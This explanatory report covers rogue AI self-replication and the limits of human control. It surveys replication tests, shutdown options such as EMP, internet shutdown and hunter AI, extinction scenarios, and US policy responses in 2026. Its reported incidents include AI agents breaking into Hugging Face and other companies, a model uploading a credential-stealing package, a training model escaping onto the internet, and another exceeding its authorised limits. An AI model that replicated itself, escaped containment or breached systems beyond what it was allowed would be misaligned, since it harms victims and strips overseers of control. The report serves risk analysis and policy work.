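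Size is also an obstacle to self-replication. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of the experts thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present.

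Responders can look for or withhold the things a copy needs. Powerful AI chips come from few suppliers, and payments leave records. Copies also need skilled upkeep, because some will crash or lose their access even if nobody is hunting them. If a fifth of the copies in the weekly-doubling example failed on their own each week, responders would have to remove only 37.5 per cent of the rest to keep the number steady, instead of 50 per cent.

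Human oversight is a weaker limit if an AI's copies run on stolen computing power, or earn money and rent computing power under false names. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario of spreading copies. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites it as one of the scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself across the world's computers and coordinate the copies.

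Copies that operated in many separate groups would be especially hard to eliminate, because responders who found one group might learn nothing about the others. Governments have had this trouble with insurgents and criminal networks, despite spending heavily to fight them. But the copies wouldn't necessarily be powerful. Companies and governments would still hold most of the world's AI chips, and would presumably be more careful about who could buy or rent them once the threat was known. The copies might survive for years without being able to do catastrophic harm. That would be less reassuring if they were much more capable than today's systems, or if they only needed to do one very harmful thing.

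### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models on many of the separate skills they would need to replicate by themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results on 11 tasks that cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

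Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to start copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

The tests ran in a closed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. According to UK AISI, a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all the component tasks, but even a model that can do them all might fail to combine them.

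If an AI had to complete four stages to copy itself, and each worked 60 per cent of the time independently of the others, only 13 per cent of attempts would succeed. A copy would need about eight attempts, on average, to produce one new copy. Whether copies could spread at that rate depends on how long each one lasts, and so on whether anyone notices the seven or so failures before each success. Each failure could set off an alarm on a well-monitored network, but a copy can keep trying if nobody is watching.

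Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes research on an AI worm that persists by continually making independent copies of itself. Its individual break-in attempts are fragile, but the group of copies survives even when many attempts fail. Responders would underestimate the danger if they judged it by the failure rate of single attempts.

Some newer models have also copied themselves between machines in a test, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Palisade Research placed several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, in a controlled network and told them to break into another computer and copy themselves onto it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. The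 test measured whether models could copy themselves when told to, and doesn't show whether they would try it without instructions.

The abilities of the best hosted models matter here because open-weight models later catch up with them. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated, using outside data, that open-weight models were four to eight months behind, and noted that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. If that gap still holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model in January will appear between May and September in a model anyone can download. The open-weight model's developer can't then withdraw the copies people have already downloaded or repair weaknesses in them.

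UK AISI describes this interval as an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. Four months is enough to fix many known software weaknesses, but it would be very little time to organise an international system for finding and removing copies. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin that in a number of cases, attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards had already switched to open models.

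### Amodei's warning about swarms

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports his warning that, within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

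Security specialists quickly objected. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they don't have to explain how they would work in practice. Sabin adds that Amodei gave few specifics, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had their safety filters off.

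Other specialists thought a swarm could do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. This is compatible with most of what the critics said. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Responders would be in serious trouble if a swarm held even a small part of the internet and replaced lost copies faster than they could remove them.

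On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments that addressed the objections about size and computing power by testing whether smaller models could spread across cheap devices. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026), the company ran a small Google model on 15 off-brand Android television boxes in one test, and found that models could replicate across a simplified test network. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic predicted that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they might be able to replicate across the internet by the end of 2026.

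According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He also thought that a company with something to sell was exaggerating somewhat. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, pointing out that if an AI worm ran on many devices without a central service, there might be no single place to shut it down.

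Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between the two. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), she says the possibility is reasonable to consider, given the incidents of the preceding months, but cautions against treating it as a prediction. She describes the likelihood as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

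The experiments weaken the claim that models are too big to spread, at least for small models. They are much weaker evidence about damage, since a small model on a television box is far less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face. Such copies would probably also multiply slowly, which would help responders. But household devices are among the hardest to clean up, because their owners seldom check them and no security team watches them. If copies were removed only as fast as Conficker was, even a slow replicator would spread faster than it was removed. Anthropic regards slow replicators mainly as a sign that faster ones, able to break into better-protected machines, would follow.

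### Three last resorts

If copies had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, removing them one at a time might be too slow. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures with potentially global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably essential to any response.

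The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which might be enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody can be sure beforehand how much equipment would fail.

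The pulse would probably damage power grids more reliably, and people need those as much as the AI does. If the AI could recover from backups while people were still without electricity and communications, the attack would have helped it. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know which data centres the copies are using, cutting the power there would be better.

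Shutting down the global internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, if anyone could do it. One way is to disrupt the routing system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more tractable because only twelve organisations run the system's central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the rest in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, stored records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since web names exist mostly for people's convenience.

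Physically disconnecting the whole internet isn't feasible. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. Any such shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety, industrial control systems and the armed forces.

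Even a perfect internet shutdown would only stop the copies from spreading, and responders would still have to remove them. In the example of 1,000 copies, responders who remove 40 per cent a week would lose if copying continued. If the shutdown stopped all copying, they could get down to one copy in about 14 weeks. But they would also have to work without the internet, and if that reduced the share they removed to 10 per cent a week, they would need about 66 weeks.

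The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find its copies and delete them. Import AI similarly suggests defensive agents that would act as the internet's white blood cells. This approach would do less damage than the other measures to the things people depend on, and it could work as fast as the rogue AI copies itself.

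A hunter AI would be hard to control. If its makers limit it strictly, it may lose to a rogue AI that has no limits, but if they give it the same freedom, it may go rogue too. An off switch would help people remove the hunter afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The hunter could have a large advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to rely on scattered devices. Vermeer thinks tools of this kind are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built one and he calls them highly speculative.

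He doesn't expect any of the three to work reliably, and puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries and companies beforehand. Leaders facing a global attack like the one in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND crisis exercise, would have little time to begin those negotiations. If copies double every week, three weeks of talks before the first removal would leave eight times as many to find. Even at the successful removal rate of 60 per cent a week, removing the extra copies would take about nine more weeks.

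## Attacks that continue after the AI is switched off

Shutting down an AI system completely, including any copies on other people's computers, ends the harm only if the harm depends on the system still running. A break-in stops if an AI agent has to choose each step, but a virus that has already left the laboratory can keep spreading.

What an attack leaves behind determines which human response can still limit the damage. The times below are rough, and they run from the moment people know what has happened:

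| What remains | What still limits the damage | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion that needed continual direction | Closing the way in, replacing passwords | Hours to days |
| Malicious software already installed | Isolating machines, rebuilding them from clean backups | Days to weeks |
| Leaked data | Cancelling stolen passwords, warning the people affected | Minutes for a password, but nobody can recall the rest |
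| Damaged equipment | Manual operation, spare parts, repair | Hours to more than a year |
| An infectious agent already released | Isolation, quarantine, treatment, vaccines | Weeks for isolation to show results, months for a new vaccine |

Switching off the AI won't repair a damaged transformer or cure a patient. It is still worthwhile when the damage is to computers, because otherwise the AI may break in again while staff are repairing them.

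### Repair as a form of control

The July attack on Hugging Face needed continual direction, so it ended when the company cut off the agents' access, but the cleanup took longer. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, though it saw no evidence of tampering with its public models. Anyone who has a stolen credential can use it, even after the agent that stole it stops running. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, the company rebuilt the affected systems, replaced the stolen credentials along with many others, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

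One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public library. Willison (2026) notes that automated scanners removed it after an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. One victim was a security company that routinely installs such packages to check them for malware, and the package sent some of its credentials back to Claude. Removing the package protected everyone who hadn't yet installed it, but the security company still had to replace its credentials, which it could do only if it knew they had been taken.

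Victims often don't know they have been attacked. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Anthropic told them on 27 July, months after the first break-in, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

For damage that continues at a steady rate,

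continuing damage = damage per day × (days to notice + days to repair).

Suppose an AI steals data that criminals then use to take $100,000 a day from a company. Switching off the AI wouldn't reduce the losses, because the criminals already have the data. If the company notices after 80 days and needs two more to stop the theft, it loses $8.2 million. Halving the time to notice would save $4 million, while halving the repair time would save $100,000.

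When the damage is obvious, repair matters more. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled much of the shipping company Maersk's network. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Luck helped as well. A power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the malware struck, so a machine there still held a clean copy of data that the whole network needed.

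Recovery is a form of human control that doesn't always depend on computers. When hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews went to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. An attacker with complete control of the grid's computers could not have prevented this from a distance. If the hackers had destroyed large transformers, however, closing the switches would not have restored power. Manufacturers build most of these transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year.

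Backups also have limits, because a company that keeps them for 30 days but discovers an intruder after 80 has only copies of a compromised system. Someone has to plan for this before an attack. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends secure-by-design principles, under which developers build in protection from the start. That protection could reasonably include a tested way to restore a system without the AI that normally runs it.

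### An outbreak that doubles every four days

Switching off the AI helps least against an infectious disease, because the damage grows by itself. If infections double every four days, then after *d* days

infections = infections at the start × 2^(d ÷ 4).

Suppose that 50 people have the disease on the first day when a response would be possible (an invented figure). The number waiting for responders depends on how late they are:

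| Delay | Infections |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 4 days | 100 |
| 8 days | 200 |
| 12 days | 400 |
| 20 days | 1,600 |
| 40 days | 51,200 |

If infections double every four days, delaying the response by 20 days allows five more doublings, so there are 32 times as many infections when it begins. This is true whether the operator switched off the AI on the day of the release or left it running, as long as the AI doesn't cause a second release or interfere with the response.

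The delay can also rule out contact tracing, the least disruptive response. If the local health department can trace the contacts of at most 500 people, it has about 13 days before the outbreak exceeds its capacity. After that, officials may have to close schools and workplaces. If the closures make infections halve every eight days, each doubling during the delay takes eight days to reverse, and the 20-day delay adds 40 days of closures.

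A 20-day delay can happen without anyone being negligent. If people fall ill five days after infection and doctors need another two weeks to see that the cases are connected, 19 days have passed. Recognising the pattern eight days sooner would cut infections to a quarter. RAND ran ten exercises on a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants, who included senior officials, ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop.

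Isolation and quarantine can stop an outbreak without a vaccine. Health authorities contained SARS in 2003, after about 8,000 known cases, largely by finding and isolating patients. This worked partly because patients seldom infected others before they were visibly ill. People with Covid-19 often spread it before they had symptoms, and in most countries the same measures slowed the disease without ending it.

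A vaccine usually comes too late to be the first defence. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record. Several governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. If infections doubled every four days, a single infection would grow to more than 33 million in that time. People would have to slow the outbreak by other means until a vaccine was ready.

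An operator that discovers its system helped cause an outbreak should still shut the system down, in case the attacker is preparing another. But the system's records may be more useful than the shutdown. If the records let doctors identify the pathogen four days earlier than laboratory work would have, and the doctors can act on that information, the response begins when there are half as many infections.

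### What novices could do with AI in 2025

Stopping the AI before the attacker releases a pathogen could prevent the whole outbreak, at least if the attacker can't manage without it. It is hard to measure how much AI helps an inexperienced attacker, because passing a written test on biology is very different from doing the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of how AI models affect novices' performance in biology. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had internet access, and half also had AI models. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

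Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered people, and other results suggest that it helped a little. Pooling the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, even when its members didn't finish. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

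The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

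The models are also more than a year old. Participants started with the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. All had their safety filters off, but Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, a real project would have been harder than the study, where participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire the materials.

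The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 per person over 39 sessions in eight weeks. If an attacker needed as much help from a hosted model, its operator would have a long time to notice and close the account before there was anything to release. No operator would have that chance if the attacker used an open-weight model.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who also examined the last resorts against a spreading AI, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of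 every human being as extinction.

They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate global warming. For nuclear war, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widespread.

Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. If everyone caught something that killed 99.99 per cent of its victims, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An even deadlier attack would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's finding that the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

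Deliberate warming came closest to disproving the hypothesis. People could adapt to ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles, but some industrial gases trap so much more heat than carbon dioxide that a few hundred million tonnes could leave nowhere habitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat, though it is unclear what part AI would play. Production on that scale would need factories and shipments, and Timothy B. Lee expects that sort of evidence to give an attacker away.

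The study's argument therefore relies heavily on people adapting. Because they flee, isolate themselves and change how they live, the attacker has to keep acting after the first attack. The study concludes that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. An AI that killed most people today would probably lose its electricity supply soon afterwards.

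Switching off the AI may be more useful against extinction than against a smaller catastrophe. If a pandemic has already killed a billion people, a shutdown can't save them, but it can prevent the hunt for survivors that extinction would require. Extinction would also take long preparation and follow-up, which give people more time to respond. The warming scenario is an exception, because once the gases are in the air, they persist for hundreds or thousands of years.

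The method is limited because three researchers who find no certain route to extinction in three areas haven't shown that none exists. We also learn little about how survivors would live by counting them. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have 100 people left, possibly none of whom could run the waterworks.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most catastrophes wouldn't meet RAND's definition of extinction. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would kill about 800 million people, but more than seven billion would survive.

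*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The attacker would then have no time limit, which would remove much of the protection that RAND finds in human adaptation.

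The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the Dutch soldiers who had died in the preceding days, and the German army was already in the country. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The Observatory suggests that the AI could hire people, as some of Lee's readers also argued, or manipulate their beliefs. Whether or not that would work, the basic objection holds, because people can lose control of their future long before they are all dead.

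Another criticism in the reply is that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods. RAND itself acknowledges that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", according to The Sociable. If three attacks each spared 1 per cent of people independently, only one person in a million would survive all three, or about 8,000 worldwide. But survival wouldn't be independent. A remote island that escaped the disease would probably escape the bombs as well, so the true number would be higher.

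Concealment helps an attacker more in some cases than in others. Doctors can isolate patients without knowing whether an outbreak is natural, so disguising its origin wouldn't necessarily delay treatment or quarantine, but it would delay the search for the attacker, who could then try again. A series of attacks on power stations or water supplies that looked like ordinary faults could be more damaging, because engineers would repair each fault without removing the attacker's access.

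Recovery also depends on people remaining free to organise it. The Dutch regained their country after five years because foreign armies drove out the occupiers. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army to help, and the AI could stop repair crews from restoring anything that threatened its control.

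## When public alarm leads to action

Repairs and quarantine deal with an attack that has already happened. Public alarm can make the next one harder by leading companies and governments to change their defences and rules, but this process is slow. Optimists hope that a warning incident, or "warning shot", will start it.

Alarm doesn't protect anyone by itself. Between the incident and a safeguard that works, six things have to happen:

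1. Somebody discloses the incident.
2. People with influence believe that it happened and that it matters.
3. They broadly agree on what caused it.
4. Politicians or executives put it ahead of other business.
5. Somebody has a remedy that would work.
6. Somebody enforces the remedy.

If each of these six had an 80 per cent chance of happening (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of all six happening would be 26 per cent (0.8^6). If the chance of disclosure fell to 20 per cent and the others stayed the same, the chance of all six happening would fall to less than 7 per cent.

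In practice the six aren't independent. A disaster that kills thousands of people is hard to hide or doubt, and the response to it is hard to postpone, so several of the six become more likely at once. A near miss makes them less likely, so the process works worst for the incidents that could serve as warnings with the least harm.

### What breaks the links

A company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's computers has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and lawsuits, and the victim often hasn't noticed the break-in. If the break-in stays secret, it can't cause the public alarm that would lead to action.

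Once an incident is public, people can accept all the facts and still disagree about the cause. Those who blame the AI system for the July attack on Hugging Face will want limits on what companies may build, while those who blame OpenAI for running a hacking test carelessly will want better-run tests.

Habituation is slower and harder to see. The tenth report that an agent has escaped from a test may get less attention than the first, particularly if nobody was hurt in the earlier escapes. After a run of harmless incidents, people may expect later ones to be harmless too, even though the agents are becoming more capable.

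Competition gives companies and governments a reason to wait for others to act first. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival, and governments similarly worry about falling behind other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage.

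Partisan division can prevent even a popular bill from passing. Once voters associate the bill with one party, legislators from the other party can lose support by voting for it, whatever they think of its contents.

### Two drug laws, a reactor and a data breach

In the autumn of 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and hadn't tested the mixture for safety, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about the deaths on 14 October and sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. The FDA could legally seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

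President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, 254 days after the FDA learned of the deaths. It required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. All the conditions for action were met in this case. The deaths were public, chemists could name the poison, and an agency already existed to enforce the rule. Supporters of reform had also been trying to get a bill through Congress since 1933, so they didn't have to start drafting one during the crisis.

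Thalidomide led to a law even faster, but that law matched the problem less well. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and injured more than 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The Washington Post told her story on 15 July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a drug law 87 days later.

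Senator Estes Kefauver had been working towards that law for more than two years, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much, but the final version did little about prices. Its best-known rule required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. A more relevant provision stopped drugs from going on sale just because the FDA hadn't objected in time. A crisis can evidently help a bill pass Congress even if its sponsor wrote it for another purpose, so people who want a particular remedy benefit from having it ready beforehand.

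The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when a warning doesn't reach the people who need it. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck, but they had realised in time. The same manufacturer had built both reactors, and one of its engineers had urged it to warn its customers, but the operators in Pennsylvania never got the warning.

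After Three Mile Island, the response was quick and fairly competent. A presidential commission reported in seven months, and by the end of the year the industry had set up an organisation to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents. But the industry could have learned the same lesson from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse, which did almost no harm.

Public alarm led to much less action after the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. Intruders took personal data on about 147 million people. Equifax discovered the break-in on 29 July and told the public 40 days later. Congress held hearings, and in May 2018 it passed a law letting people freeze their credit files for free. The law helped victims protect themselves but didn't make companies better at protecting data. Equifax later agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million, but Congress did not pass a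 general data-security law in response to the breach.

Members of Congress had bills ready in 2017 too, so having a draft isn't enough to get a law passed. They had disagreed for years about whether a federal law should override state laws, and the breach didn't settle that. Congress now has the same disagreement about AI.

### What Congress did after July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, and OpenAI announced on the 21st that its agents were responsible. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, most of which they had presumably already written. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep a means of shutting their systems down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need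 ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). 24 Kanal's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*, a Ukrainian report based on Politico's, adds that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

Pressure on Congress increased in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several AI companies agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Trump responded by calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The House had only one working week left before its break for the November elections.

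On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips most of the usual steps but that any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he argued the requirement was so broad it could cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

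Paul's objection has some merit, because suddenly stopping a system that doctors depend on may do harm. A revenue or computing threshold like the one in the House bill would address much of this concern. A Republican proposed the bill and another Republican stopped it, so the dispute was not simply between the parties. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to act, according to the conservative site RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). The Republican leader, John Thune, blamed Democrats, accusing them of politicising the issue and holding up an older AI bill that had passed the Commerce Committee in 2024.

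Other efforts were bipartisan but did not get much further. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

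On 9 September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face attack. It would require NIST to work out how organisations should find, track and control the agents they use. The FRONTIER Act is much broader. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A separate bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence.

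None of these bills had become law by December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What companies and the White House did

OpenAI acted faster than Congress. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. After a model in training got onto the internet in September, the company paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a finished product costs revenue, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. But OpenAI chose these measures itself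 and can reverse them.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with measures such as internal and external safety auditors, and says it left room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

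The table also includes two state laws that were already on the books before the July attack.

| Step | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Nobody | August pause over, while OpenAI decides when the September pause ends |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody | October release shelved |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, if it passes | Introduced 23 July, not law |
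| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models, if it passes | Fast track blocked 16 September, not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, which would have to write standards, if it passes | Announced 9 September, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most advanced models, if it passes | Under revision, not law |
| White House accord | Nobody | Signed 29 September |
| Federal practices for control incidents | Nobody | Published 16 October |
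| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The kill switch bills would help most with shutdown, which caused the least trouble in the 2026 incidents. In July OpenAI could stop its own agents, but it didn't know that they were attacking anyone. A legal duty to keep a working switch would have been more relevant in September, when the automatic stop failed. Neither bill would provide a way to shut down copies of an open-weight model. The Stop Rogue AI Act and the FRONTIER Act come closer to addressing the main problem, because they deal with monitoring agents and reporting what they do.

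### What voters were alarmed about

A nationwide poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party were almost evenly split (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Voters who agree on the goal but don't believe either party will deliver it give politicians only a weak incentive to act.

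Another poll, in October, asked about particular dangers. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, with majorities in every partisan group. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, and Democrats (40 per cent) and Republicans (24 per cent) were further apart on that question. People were most worried about something that had happened that summer, as one would expect if the incidents had alarmed them. But without answers to the same question from before July, it's impossible to say how much the incidents changed people's views.

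Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Some accounts of the poll say the question covered AI and data centres together. Voters were still more worried about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

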